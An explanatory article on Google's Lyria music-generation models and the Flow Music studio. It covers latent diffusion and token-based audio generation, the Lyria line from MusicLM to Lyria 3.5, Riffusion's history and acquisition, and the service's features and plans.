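# Google's Lyria 3.5 music model and the Flow Music Spaces studio

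## The two July 2026 releases and how AI song generators work

Lyria 3.5 is an AI model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, that turns a written description into a whole song, with lyrics and a singing voice. Google launched it on 29 July 2026 in Google Flow Music, an online service for making songs (Google, 2026). On 24 July, Google had upgraded Spaces, a tool in the same service. In Spaces, a user describes an instrument, an audio effect or a small music app in ordinary language and an AI writes the code for it, which Google calls vibe coding. The upgrade also let users generate and edit songs in Spaces.

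Lyria generates the audio, and Flow Music is the service built around it. Google Labs, the company's home for experimental products, presents Flow Music as a music studio with "an AI producer" that users ask for songs and changes in a chat. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*, the service also uses other Google models, with Gemini handling the chat, Veo the video and Nano Banana the images. In Spaces, one part of Flow Music, a user can ask for an instrument and get a piece of software. The examples in Google's *ProducerAI*, a February 2026 post that uses the service's earlier name, range from a simple keyboard to a modular environment in which the user patches sound components together on screen. Users can also ask Spaces for a song, which a Lyria model produces as a recording.

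Google announced the Spaces upgrade in a post on X and Lyria 3.5 in a separate blog post that does not mention Spaces. Mirchandani (2026), in *Google Flow Music Spaces is becoming an all-in-one AI music studio*, described Spaces as a studio before the new model was public. On 24 July Flow Music still ran on Lyria 3 Pro, the March model that Forsgren (2026), in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists*, had promoted alongside the service in May. The song features in Spaces therefore debuted on the older model, and their output in the first five days is not evidence about Lyria 3.5. By 4 August Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) described Flow Music as a whole as "powered by" Lyria 3.5, presumably including Spaces, though Google gave no separate date for the switch. On 4 September Google (2026) also added the model to the Gemini app and to its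 interface for developers.

### Some musical terms

Tempo is the speed of a piece in beats per minute; at 120 beats per minute, a beat falls every half second. Most popular songs have sections called verses, whose words change each time, and a chorus, which returns with the same words and tune. They often also have a bridge, a contrasting passage late in the song. A stem is a separated part of a recording, such as the vocals or the drums. A digital audio workstation (DAW) is software for recording, arranging and mixing music on several tracks. Since October 2026, producers have been able to run the tools they build in Spaces inside a DAW, according to Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026).

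### From sound waves to latents

Google has disclosed very little about how Lyria works. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), describes the architecture only as "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". The card applies to Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions", which would include Lyria 3.5, but Google DeepMind last updated it in March, four months before that model came out. The general explanation below therefore relies on details that developers of other systems of the same type have published, and Lyria 3.5 may differ on any particular point.

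A digital recording is a long list of numbers. Each number, a sample, gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. Lyria 3.5 produces stereo sound at 44,100 samples a second, according to Google's *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide. Three minutes of that, with two channels and 180 seconds, comes to

44,100 × 2 × 180 = 15,876,000 values.

Some early neural networks generated audio one sample at a time. Even if such a network produced both channels together, it would have to make 7.9 million predictions for this song, each depending on the ones before it.

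Latent diffusion avoids this by working on a compressed description of the sound. A network called an encoder converts the waveform into a much shorter sequence of frames, each a small set of numbers that describes a short stretch of audio. These numbers are the latents. A second network, the decoder, turns them back into a waveform. Developers train the two together on real recordings, adjusting both until the decoder's output closely matches the encoder's input.

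At 25 frames a second, the three-minute song shrinks to 25 × 180 = 4,500 frames. Google has not published Lyria's rate, so this one is illustrative, but it is realistic. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for songs with vocals that uses the same rate. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability AI's model for instrumental music and sound effects, which uses a lower rate and puts more numbers in each frame. For three minutes of stereo, the two designs compare as follows:

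| | Values in the waveform | Latent frames | Numbers per frame | Numbers in all latents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 (48,000 samples a second) | 17,280,000 | 4,500 | 64 | 288,000 | 60-fold |
| Stable Audio 3 (44,100 samples a second) | 15,876,000 | about 1,938 | 256 | about 496,000 | 32-fold |

The drop in the number of frames affects the amount of computation more than the drop in the total count of numbers does. Both models use a transformer, a network that relates the positions in a sequence to one another. When it compares every position with every other, the work grows with the square of the sequence's length. That means about 20 million pairs for 4,500 frames, compared with about 63 trillion for the 7.9 million sampling instants of the uncompressed song.

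Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) report in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that decoders working from highly compressed latents lose high frequencies, phase coherence (the exact alignment of sound waves in time) and some of the stereo image. A cymbal in a generated song may therefore sound dull because of the decoder, even if the latents were good. *DiffRhythm* (2025), another system that generates full songs with vocals, addresses this with a decoder trained to rebuild lossless audio from latents of recordings already degraded by compression.

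### Training on captioned recordings

Once the encoder and decoder are finished, the developers train a third network to generate new music, using recordings paired with captions. Google DeepMind says only that Lyria 3's training audio had text captions "at different levels of detail". Gong and colleagues introduced similar variety because the captions in their training data were dense, while real users tend to type a few words. They had a language model rewrite captions into shorter forms, down to a single style keyword.

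Few recordings come with a usable description, so developers often have other models write one. Gong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to annotate 5 million audio samples, trained their own captioning model on those annotations, and then ran it on a collection of 27 million samples.

The training task itself is to undo damage. The developers take the latents of a real recording and mix in random numbers, which engineers call noise. (This noise goes into the compressed description, so it is not the same thing as hiss on a tape.) In Stable Audio 3 the mixture is

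noisy latent = (1 − *t*) × clean latent + *t* × noise,

where *t* runs from 0, the untouched recording, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the value of *t* and the caption. It must predict the difference between the noise and the clean latent, which amounts to predicting which way the noise lies.

Suppose, with invented values, that one number in a frame has a clean value of 0.8, the random noise is −0.4, and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the network should predict −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting *t* times that prediction from the mixture recovers the clean value, 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. Training repeats this for all the numbers in a latent at once, over millions of recordings and every level of noise, adjusting the network each time to reduce its error. At low noise the network mostly restores detail, but at high noise hardly anything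 of the recording is left, so it has to rely on the caption and on what music in general is like.

This version of the method is called flow matching. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself along a slightly different path. Modrzejewski and colleagues treat the two as one family, and Google has not said which one Lyria uses.

### Generating a song

To make a new song, the system starts with latents made of random numbers. The network predicts the direction of the noise, the system moves the latents slightly in the opposite direction, and the process repeats. Without any speed-up, Stable Audio 3 needs 50 to 100 of these steps.

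Each of these steps refines the whole song. After ten steps out of fifty, the model has a rough version of the entire song, not a finished first fifth. The number of steps therefore does not grow with the length of the song, although each step takes more computation when there are more frames.

Taking one big step would be faster but gives a poor result. The same pure noise could come from many different songs, and a network trained to keep its average error small will produce something close to their average. Evans and colleagues found that a one-step version trained this way produced audio without fine detail. They fixed this with a second round of training, in which another network compares the output with real recordings and the generator is trained to do well in that comparison. After that, a few steps are enough, and their largest model generates up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of audio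 in 1.8 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip. Gong and colleagues cut their number of steps from 50 to between 4 and 8. Google has not published a step count for Lyria.

The user's text acts at every step. A text encoder converts the prompt into sets of numbers, and the generating network consults them each time it makes a prediction. Many systems then strengthen the effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training the developers leave out the caption at random, so that the same network can also predict without one. During generation the system asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

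guided prediction = prediction without text + *w* × (prediction with text − prediction without text).

If the network predicts −1.0 for some number without the prompt and −1.2 with it, a weight *w* of 5 gives −1.0 + 5 × (−0.2) = −2.0. A higher weight improves prompt adherence, which is how closely the output follows the prompt. It also reduces variety, so someone who asks ten times for "a sad piano ballad" will get ballads that are more alike.

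Some models take certain instructions separately. Stable Audio 3 takes the length in seconds as a separate number. In ACE-Step 1.5, a language model acts as a planner, expanding a short request into a plan with tempo, key, duration, sections and lyrics, which a diffusion model then renders as sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues note a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the diffusion model trains on clean plans taken from real songs but then has to work from the planner's imperfect ones. Lyrics are difficult in any case, because a diffusion model works on the whole song at once and has to place each word at the right moment. Lyria 3 outputs lyrics as text along with the audio, but Google has not disclosed whether a separate language model writes them, or how Lyria 3.5 receives a requested tempo or duration.

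After the last step, the decoder converts the finished latents into a waveform that the user can play. In the illustrative case, 4,500 frames become 15,876,000 values.

The same system can also edit songs. Replacing part of a song, such as a weak second verse, is called inpainting. The system encodes the song, marks which frames to keep, and generates the rest, using the kept frames as context so that the new passage fits. To extend a song, it keeps all the existing frames and fills in empty ones added after the end. Evans and colleagues trained their model for both tasks by hiding randomly chosen segments in 10% of training examples and everything after some point in another 10%. Flow Music can also replace sections and extend tracks, but Google has not said whether it uses this method.

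### The other main design

Token models are an alternative to diffusion and work much more like a chatbot. Their compressed description consists of entries from a fixed vocabulary, which the network predicts in order from the start of the music to its end. MusicGen, an open model from Meta and the running example used by Modrzejewski and colleagues, describes each second of sound with 50 frames of four tokens each. It needs 1,503 steps for a 30-second clip, and longer clips need more. But a token model can begin to play music before it has finished generating it, and it can continue an existing piece without special training. Newer song generators often combine the two designs, using a token model for the outline and diffusion for the sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues found only one study that compared a token model with a flow-matching model using the same data and architecture, and neither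 was better overall.

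## Lyria models from 2023 to March 2026

Before Lyria, Google built a text-to-music model called MusicLM, which it trained on 280,000 hours of recordings (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023). The model first predicted an outline of the music, using 25 tokens for each second of audio, and then the detailed sound, using 600. Its pieces were up to five minutes long, in mono, with 24,000 samples a second, a little over half the rate of a CD. In a listening test, raters heard two ten-second clips and judged which one better fitted a written caption. Each source appeared in 600 comparisons. Real recordings won 472, MusicLM 312, and Riffusion, a 2022 model by Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros, 158.

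MusicLM handled negations badly and could not follow instructions about the order of events in a piece. Agostinelli and colleagues had no plans to release the model. They listed lyrics, better vocals, a higher sample rate and sections such as verse and chorus as future work, and the Lyria models added most of these improvements over the next three years.

### The first Lyria, November 2023

Google DeepMind and YouTube introduced Lyria on 16 November 2023 with an experiment called Dream Track, which made soundtracks of up to 30 seconds for YouTube Shorts. A user typed an idea and picked one of nine participating artists, including Charlie Puth, Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain. Lyria then generated lyrics, a backing track and an AI version of the artist's voice together, according to Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023). Only a small group of selected creators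 in the United States could try it, according to YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI*.

In the same announcement, Google showed tools for professional musicians. A producer could hum a melody and get a horn line, turn beatboxing into a drum loop, or play chords on a keyboard and hear a choir sing them. Google collected tools like these in the Music AI Sandbox, which it shared with musicians through YouTube's Music AI Incubator.

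From the start, Lyria's output also carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets Google recognize audio made with its AI. SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time, and adds the watermark there. Google DeepMind designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

### MusicFX DJ and the Sandbox, 2024

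By October 2024 Google had turned Dream Track into a generator of instrumental soundtracks for US creators. Google DeepMind's *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* (2024) reported that change along with a new version of MusicFX DJ, a web tool that played an endless stream of generated music. Users typed several prompts, such as a genre and an instrument, and changed the mix with sliders while the music played. Google designed the controls with the musician Jacob Collier, and users could remove and restore the drums or bass with them, for instance to build up to a drop. The stream was in stereo at 48,000 samples a second, twice MusicLM's rate, and users could download 60 seconds of it.

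The next version of the Sandbox, still open only to invited testers, added a multitrack view, loop generation, and inpainting to connect parts of a piece.

### Lyria 2, April 2025

Google DeepMind announced Lyria 2 on 24 April 2025 in *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025), and opened the Sandbox to more US musicians. By then the Sandbox had three main tools. Create generated musical parts from a description, and musicians could place their own lyrics on a timeline and set the tempo and key. Extend continued an existing clip. Edit changed a clip's mood or genre, altered part of it, or built a transition between two sections. According to *Music Generation for Pros*, clips lasted roughly 30 seconds, and the Sandbox could now sing a user's lyrics for the first time.

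Developers got a narrower version of Lyria 2 on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. It makes only instrumental music, in 32.8-second clips and from prompts in US English, according to Google Cloud's *Lyria*, so whether Lyria 2 could sing depended on where a person used it. Developers can add a negative prompt, which lists things to leave out and offers a way around MusicLM's trouble with negations. They can also set a seed, a number that makes the same prompt produce the same clip again. Google released this version on 27 October 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Lyria 2*. The first Lyria had also reached Vertex AI, but only for developers whom Google had approved in advance.

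### Lyria RealTime

Google DeepMind announced Lyria RealTime together with Lyria 2, but people had already been using Lyria RealTime in MusicFX DJ, where it first appeared. It streams music for as long as the user listens instead of producing a finished track.

*Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) sets three requirements for a live music model. It has to generate at least one second of audio per second. Each moment of music may depend only on what the model has already played and what the user has done so far. The delay between moving a control and hearing the effect has to be short. The paper describes two such models with the same general architecture. Magenta RealTime is open, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Lyria RealTime runs on Google's servers and has more controls.

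Both are token models. They divide a second of sound into 25 frames, each a stack of tokens in which the first few capture the main features and the later ones add detail. The music then grows in chunks of two seconds. For each new chunk, Magenta RealTime reads a rough version of the previous ten seconds, using only the first four tokens of every frame, plus 12 tokens for the requested style:

4 × 25 × 10 + 12 = 1,012 tokens.

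It uses these to predict 16 tokens for each of the 50 new frames, 800 in all, and a decoder turns them into sound. The ten-second window then moves forward two seconds and the process repeats. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the model generates 1.8 seconds of audio per second, so a chunk takes about 1.1 seconds and is ready before the previous one finishes playing. Lyria RealTime has an additional small network that adds 48 finer tokens to each frame, which slightly improves fidelity.

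The sliders work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or audio, and a network assigns the numbers so that a recording and a fitting description of it end up close together. The system averages the embeddings of the user's prompts, giving each the weight *w* that its slider shows:

style = (*w*₁ × embedding₁ + *w*₂ × embedding₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

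With "techno" at a weight of 3 and "flute" at 1, the mixture is three quarters techno and one quarter flute. The Lyria Team found that a mixture like this is close to the embedding of the single prompt "techno flute".

During training, the model gets its style from embeddings of recordings, but users supply text. Text and audio embeddings differed enough for a small network to tell them apart more than 90% of the time, and the sound got worse when the style came from text. For Lyria RealTime, the team therefore trained another network to convert text embeddings into ones that resemble embeddings of high-quality recordings.

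Lyria RealTime also has controls for tempo, key, brightness (the amount of high-frequency sound) and density (how busy the music is), and for switching groups of instruments on and off. The team had no recordings labeled with tempo, so it estimated tempo with beat-detection software. Other software separated the stems and measured the remaining properties. The model predicts tokens for these properties before it predicts the audio. If the user leaves a control alone, the system uses the model's own prediction; otherwise it shifts the probabilities toward the user's setting.

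Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a dark, medium or bright sound, and the user's slider gives them weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives 0.025, 0.045 and 0.16, which become about 0.11, 0.20 and 0.70 when rescaled to add up to 1. A bright sound is now the most likely, but a dark one remains possible if it follows much more naturally from the preceding music. The team preferred this to a hard override because a user can easily ask for a combination that never occurred in training.

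Because of the chunks, a new prompt takes two seconds or more to affect the music. *DEMON* (2026), which presents a competing system, adds that Lyria RealTime's controls cannot vary within a chunk and that the model does not revise what it has already generated.

The short memory matters more for songs. Ten seconds at 120 beats per minute is 20 beats, or five bars of four beats, which is enough to keep a riff or a chord progression going. But when a chorus should return after a 30-second verse, the first chorus is no longer in the window, so the model cannot refer back to it. The Lyria Team acknowledged that neither model creates longer song structures by itself.

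The team also watched five music enthusiasts use MusicFX DJ for 20 minutes each. Several compared it to improvising with other people or building a track in layers. One liked the constant small variations but had no way to recover a melody that had dropped out. Control was good with one or two prompts and became less predictable with more. A study of five people by the model's own developers cannot show how common these reactions are, but the inability to recover a melody follows directly from the design.

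### Lyria 3, February 2026

Lyria 3 makes finished tracks using latent diffusion, which refines the whole piece at each step. The opening can therefore depend on the ending, and two choruses a minute apart can match. But the user generally hears nothing until the track is complete and cannot steer it along the way. The Lyria Team noted that many latent diffusion systems generate music faster than it plays, but not in order from beginning to end, so speed is not the main obstacle to using them live. *DEMON* describes a diffusion system that runs in real time, so the division between the two Lyria branches reflects Google's choices as well as the technology.

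It is unclear when Google adopted latent diffusion for finished tracks. Its announcements of the first Lyria and Lyria 2 do not describe either model's architecture.

Google released Lyria 3 on 18 February 2026 as a beta feature of its AI assistant, the Gemini app. Users could describe a track or upload a photo or video, and the app returned 30 seconds of music with cover art. Google's *A new way to express yourself* named three improvements over earlier Lyria models: automatic lyrics, more control over style, vocals and tempo, and more realistic and complex music. Dream Track had already generated lyrics in 2023, but only as an experiment for a few creators, and Lyria 2 sang only words that the user supplied. With Lyria 3, any adult with the app could get a song with lyrics from one sentence, in eight languages including Hindi, Japanese and Korean. Google also brought Lyria 3 to Dream Track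 and began extending that tool beyond the United States.

Unlike the original Dream Track, Lyria 3 did not imitate particular singers. Google said that if a prompt names an artist, Gemini treats the name as a broad indication of style or mood.

Google presented the feature as a way to make something fun to share, not a "musical masterpiece". Google DeepMind's *Lyria* page lists Hayk Martiros among the developers of Lyria 3. MusicLM had outperformed his Riffusion model three years before.

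### Lyria 3 Pro, March 2026

A month later, Lyria 3 Pro raised the maximum length from 30 seconds to about three minutes, enough for an ordinary pop song with distinct sections. According to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*, users could now ask for intros, verses, choruses and bridges in the prompt. MusicLM had produced longer pieces in 2023, but it did not write lyrics or let users control sections.

The developer release came in two versions, which Google's cloud documentation dates to 25 March 2026. Lyria 3 Pro makes whole songs, and Lyria 3 Clip makes 30-second pieces faster, for uses such as background loops. Developers can call both models from their own programs through an API. Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* describes controls for the tempo and for when lyrics start and end. It also introduced a "composer mode" in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its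 models. In this mode, the user builds a song section by section and sets the timing and intensity of each.

Google released Lyria 3 Pro in several products at once. Both free and paying users could use it in ProducerAI, the service that became Flow Music. In the Gemini app, Google offered the longer tracks to paying subscribers first.

| Model | Announced | Maximum length | Inputs | Vocals | Where Google offered it |
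|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | January 2023 | 5 minutes | Text, hummed or played melody | Yes, but no lyrics generation | Research paper, with no release planned at the time |
| Lyria | November 2023 | 30 seconds in Dream Track | Topic and choice of artist | AI versions of nine artists' voices | Dream Track; later Vertex AI for approved developers |
| Lyria 2 | April 2025 | 32.8 seconds on Vertex AI | Text; also lyrics and audio in the Sandbox | In the Sandbox only | Music AI Sandbox, Vertex AI |
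| Lyria RealTime | April 2025 | Continuous stream | Weighted text prompts and live controls | No control over lyrics | MusicFX DJ, API |
| Lyria 3 | February 2026 | 30 seconds | Text, photos, videos | Yes, with automatic lyrics | Gemini app, Dream Track |
| Lyria 3 Pro | March 2026 | About 3 minutes | Text, images | Yes, with automatic lyrics and sections on request | Gemini app, ProducerAI, Google Vids, Vertex AI, AI Studio, API |

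### Lyria 3's model card

Google DeepMind published Lyria 3's model card, a short document describing the model and its limits, on the day of the launch and revised it in March. The card gives the architecture as latent diffusion but omits the model's size. It lists text as the only input, even though Gemini users could upload photos and videos. In Google's demonstration app for developers, Gemini analyzes a video and writes a text prompt for Lyria, and the Gemini app may work similarly.

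Google DeepMind does not disclose how much captioned audio it used to train the model. The developers removed duplicates and filtered the recordings for safety and quality. They trained the model on TPUs, Google's own chips.

Google DeepMind then trained Lyria 3 further with supervised fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates music, people or another program score it, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring results more likely. For Lyria 3, the scores came from "human and critic feedback". Google DeepMind does not define the critic, which is probably a network that rates outputs automatically. The card lists both methods among its measures against risks, along with dataset filtering and watermarking, so it does not establish how much they contributed to the quality of the music.

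Earlier work at Google suggests that this kind of tuning can make a large difference. *MusicRL* (2024) compares three ways of tuning MusicLM. Listeners preferred the version tuned on automatic scores, for sound quality and for how well the music matched the text, to the original in 83% of the comparisons that had a winner. They preferred the version tuned on the choices of MusicLM's users 74% of the time. A version that combined the two methods beat each of the alternatives more than 62% of the time. Google DeepMind said in October 2024 that its latest music models used a "novel reinforcement learning approach". MusicLM was a token model, however, so the method for Lyria 3 may be quite different.

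Google DeepMind worked with music experts on a set of prompts to test whether the model could represent genres, moods and instruments, including some unlike those in its training data. It used both people and automated measures to assess musical quality, vocals, audio fidelity and prompt adherence, and compared the model with Lyria 2 and several other music models.

In two sentences of published results, Google DeepMind reports that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" over Lyria 2 in audio fidelity and, in songs with lyrics, followed both simple and complex instructions more accurately. The model card gives no scores, number of raters or margin of error, so readers cannot tell how large the improvements were. It also omits results for musical quality and vocals, two of the four things assessed, and does not name the other models or report how they did. The MusicLM paper had included the number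 of wins for every system in its listening test, including a rival's.

Scores alone would not settle how good the music is, because people disagree about music. In *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, an episode of the Google AI: Release Notes podcast with three members of the Google DeepMind team, the discussion of evaluation focused on taste, expertise and the "vibe" of a track. Such subjective judgments make it more important to know who the listeners were and how often they agreed.

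### What the card implies about Lyria 3.5

Taken literally, the card's phrase "and subsequent versions" would make Lyria 3.5 a latent diffusion model too, but a general statement from March is weak evidence about a model that Google released on 29 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all its cards, lists a separate card for Lyria 3.5 dated the day of the launch. That card takes precedence over the Lyria 3 card on any point specific to the newer model.

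It is reasonable to infer from the older card that Lyria 3.5 keeps Lyria 3's basic design. The version number suggests a refinement, and Lyria 3.5, like Lyria 3 Pro, turns text or images into songs of up to three minutes with lyrics. But models with similar inputs and outputs can work differently, and the family name doesn't settle the question, since Lyria 3 shares it with Lyria RealTime, a token model. Google's developer page for Lyria 3.5 covers formats and inputs but not the architecture. Even if the basic design is the same, Google could have changed the model's size, training data or tuning, and any of those could account for a difference in how the songs sound.

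## From Riffusion to Google Flow Music, 2022 to June 2026

Google Flow Music grew out of Riffusion, a free program that Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros released in December 2022 as a hobby project. Riffusion generated short pieces of music from text, using a model built to generate images. It went viral, and the two musicians formed a company around it. Google bought the company in February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*. By then, the company had long been using models that could make whole songs.

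### How Riffusion turned images into music

The images were spectrograms. To make one, software cuts a recording into short, overlapping windows and works out which sine waves would add up to the sound in each. Each window becomes a column of pixels. A pixel's vertical position represents a frequency, and its color represents the strength of the wave at that frequency. A held note appears as a horizontal line and a drum hit as a vertical one.

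Forsgren and Martiros (2022) built *Riffusion* by training Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text, further on spectrograms with text descriptions, without changing its design. The model learned to remove noise from compressed images, much as a newer music model removes noise from compressed audio. They found that a prompt could work even if its words had never appeared in the music captions, because the text encoder had already learned many words from captioned images.

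For a prompt such as "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo", the model generated a spectrogram, which separate software converted into an audio clip of about five seconds.

That conversion was a weak point. Each sine wave in a window has an amplitude and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave starts. Forsgren and Martiros considered phases too chaotic for the model to learn, so Riffusion's images held only amplitudes, and the software had to estimate the phases.

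Suppose a note vibrates 440 times a second and each window starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one. The wave completes 4.4 cycles in that time, so its phase in the second window should be 0.4 of a cycle further along. If the phase estimate is off by a third of a cycle, two overlapping pieces of equal strength add up to half the correct height, and if it is off by half a cycle, they cancel out.

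Riffusion estimated the phases with the 1984 Griffin-Lim algorithm. The algorithm starts with arbitrary phases, builds a waveform and computes a new spectrogram from it. It then keeps the new phases, restores the original amplitudes and repeats. Because the windows overlap, each round pushes neighboring phases toward agreement. According to Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, the aim is a complete spectrogram whose amplitudes match the desired ones. But a model can generate a spectrogram that no real sound would produce, and then no set of phases fits exactly.

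Neural networks that convert spectrograms to sound can have similar trouble. *Mel Spectrogram Inversion with Stable Pitch*, a paper by Apple researchers, found that some networks designed for speech made sustained musical notes waver in pitch. It attributed the wavering to phases that did not line up over time.

Riffusion's images also lost some detail in frequency. Their vertical axis used the mel scale, on which equal distances sound like equal steps in pitch. Each row near the top therefore covered a wider band of frequencies than a row near the bottom, and the image did not separate frequencies within the same band.

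The other big limitation was length. Forsgren and Martiros could not just join several clips, because the clips differed in key, tempo and the position of the first beat. Instead, they started every clip from the same seed image, partly covered in noise, so that the model kept the beat while changing the rest. The default strength of this change was 0.75. Higher values gave more variety but could quickly make the tempo chaotic.

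Even then the transitions were abrupt, so they had the model move gradually between two prompts, or between two sets of starting noise. One example goes from the sound of typing to jazz in 20 steps. The music could continue indefinitely on a graphics chip that could produce each clip in under five seconds. But changing gradually from one sound to another does not produce a song with a returning chorus, and the program had no separate input for lyrics.

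Later systems that compress the waveform itself avoid much of this. Their decoders rebuild the complete sound, including its phase, though still imperfectly. These systems can also generate several minutes of music as one piece.

### From hobby project to ProducerAI

In October 2023 Forsgren and Martiros raised $4 million for their startup in a round led by the investment firm Greycroft. By then their app could generate short "riffs" with vocals and cover art, according to *Generative AI Music Startup Riffusion Raises $4M* (2023).

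Riffusion began generating full songs in early 2025 with a new model called Fuzz, which accepted text, audio clips or images as prompts. The company, then a team of 10, offered Fuzz free on the web and said it would learn each user's taste. VentureBeat's *Riffusion's free AI music platform could be the Spotify of the future* reported that Fuzz beat competing models in blind listening tests that used the same lyrics and descriptions. The article does not name the competitors or give any scores, so the result is hard to assess.

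The startup launched ProducerAI in July 2025 as Riffusion's successor, at first with its own music model. Users now worked through a chat, where they could ask for a song, listen to it and request changes rather than write one prompt and hope for a good result. Elias Roman, a senior director of product management at Google Labs, later contrasted this approach with services where users "roll the slot machine".

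### Acquisition and a new name

Google announced on 24 February 2026 that ProducerAI was joining Google Labs. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that represented Google, called the deal an acquisition, though Google's blog post did not use that word. Google did not announce a price. Music Business Worldwide, citing a LinkedIn post by a ProducerAI executive, reported that the whole team appeared to be moving to Google, some to Labs and some to Google DeepMind. Forsgren stayed with the service as its group product manager.

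ProducerAI switched to a preview version of Lyria 3 less than a week after the model debuted in the Gemini app. The sale gave a small company access to Google's music, language, image and video models, and gave Google a finished product with paying customers. Roman had been through a similar deal in 2014, when Google bought his own music startup, Songza.

In MusicRadar's *Google's ProducerAI can create customized instruments and effects in your browser*, the technology editor found the songs similar to those of the rival services Suno and Udio, convincing as imitations of a genre but lacking "soul, flair and humanity". Spaces impressed the magazine more, despite some glitches. In about ten minutes, the magazine built a drum machine and a granular synthesizer, which makes new sounds out of tiny fragments of audio.

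In April Google renamed the service Google Flow Music, to match Flow, its AI video tool. KOCPC's *Google Names Its Music Expansion ‘Google Flow Music’!* (2026) reported the change on 20 April. At the same time, Google added editing features that let users replace or extend parts of a track. 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’* lists some of Google's suggested prompts, such as extending a quiet piano intro into "a massive dubstep drop" or trying five versions of a guitar solo.

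### The Believe deal and Google I/O, May 2026

On 6 May Google announced a partnership with Believe, which distributes and promotes recordings for artists and labels. Believe also owns TuneCore, which independent musicians pay to put their music on streaming services. Under the deal, Believe offers Flow Music to artists, producers and songwriters at both companies. Believe and TuneCore would select a group of them to meet Google's product team every week and give feedback.

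TuneCore also gives its artists bonus credits for Flow Music, though the number isn't listed on its help page. The deal gave Google a way to reach people who already release music. Forsgren assured them that Google "doesn't claim ownership" of original content made with the service, but whether a user can copyright a generated song is a separate legal question.

Google announced more features on 19 May at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. Users could now change only a selected part of a song, for example by translating the lyrics, switching the genre or adjusting the instruments, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). They could also develop a passage in a new direction, FutureFive New Zealand reported.

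Another addition, covers, changes the style of a whole song but keeps its melody and structure. News outlets described its purpose differently. SiliconANGLE's *Google Flow adds agentic brainstorming, more precise editing tools and sharing features* (2026) reported that Roman talked about taking "a famous song" and changing its style and lyrics. Android Central's *Google I/O gets into a Flow* (2026) instead described users reworking their own tracks, such as remaking a rock song as lo-fi, a mellow style with a deliberately rough sound. The difference matters because other people usually own the rights to a famous melody. Google's list of I/O announcements does not mention covers.

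9to5Google's *Google Flow AI video editing & music tools getting dedicated apps* (2026) reported that Google had also introduced an iPhone app, with an Android version to follow. The website remained the fuller version of the service. Subscribers to Google's AI plans could make music videos with a new model, Gemini Omni, choosing the style, characters and scenes to suit the song.

### The service in June 2026

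By June, people used Flow Music mostly by chatting with an agent that Google calls the Producer. They could make requests in everyday language or in studio terms. In its App Store listing, Google suggests requests such as "make the bass punchier" or "sing lyrics in a deeper voice". TuneCore's help page has a more technical example, adding a quarter-note delay to a synthesizer part, which usually produces an echo one beat later.

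Behind the chat interface, Lyria 3 Pro generated the audio, Gemini handled conversation, Nano Banana made images and Veo made video. Google's App Store listing still named Veo in early June, after Omni's announcement, so Omni had apparently not replaced it entirely.

Google has not explained how Gemini passes a request on to Lyria. Presumably Gemini determines whether the request calls for a new song or an edit, then turns a vague instruction into a more precise prompt. If so, a disappointing song could result from either Gemini misinterpreting the request or a weakness in Lyria, and a listener couldn't easily tell which.

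Flow Music also had social features. Users could publish songs, follow other people and make playlists. They could remix any song, video or Space that its creator had made public.

### Plans and credits

Flow Music has a free plan and three paid ones, and it charges for generation in credits. The table gives the US prices in Google's App Store listing from early June 2026. The limits come from *FlowMusic API v1* (2026), a page dated 3 June from a company that sells developers unofficial access to the service.

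| Plan | Monthly price | Yearly price | Monthly credits | Approximate songs a month | Generations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | None, only a daily allowance | Not stated | 2 |
| Starter | $7.99 | $70.99 | 3,000 | 600 | 8 |
| Plus | $24.99 | $214.99 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12 |
| Member | $64.00 | $569.99 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 16 |

Google confirms the Starter limits on its help page for Google AI Plus, a general subscription that includes the Starter plan. The page also lists commercial use rights as a benefit of the plan. Google had offered subscribers the same 3,000 credits in April, under the ProducerAI name. The more expensive AI Pro and AI Ultra subscriptions also include Flow Music. RGB.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion*, based on Google's help pages as of 12 August, matches AI Pro and AI Ultra to Flow Music's Plus and Member plans.

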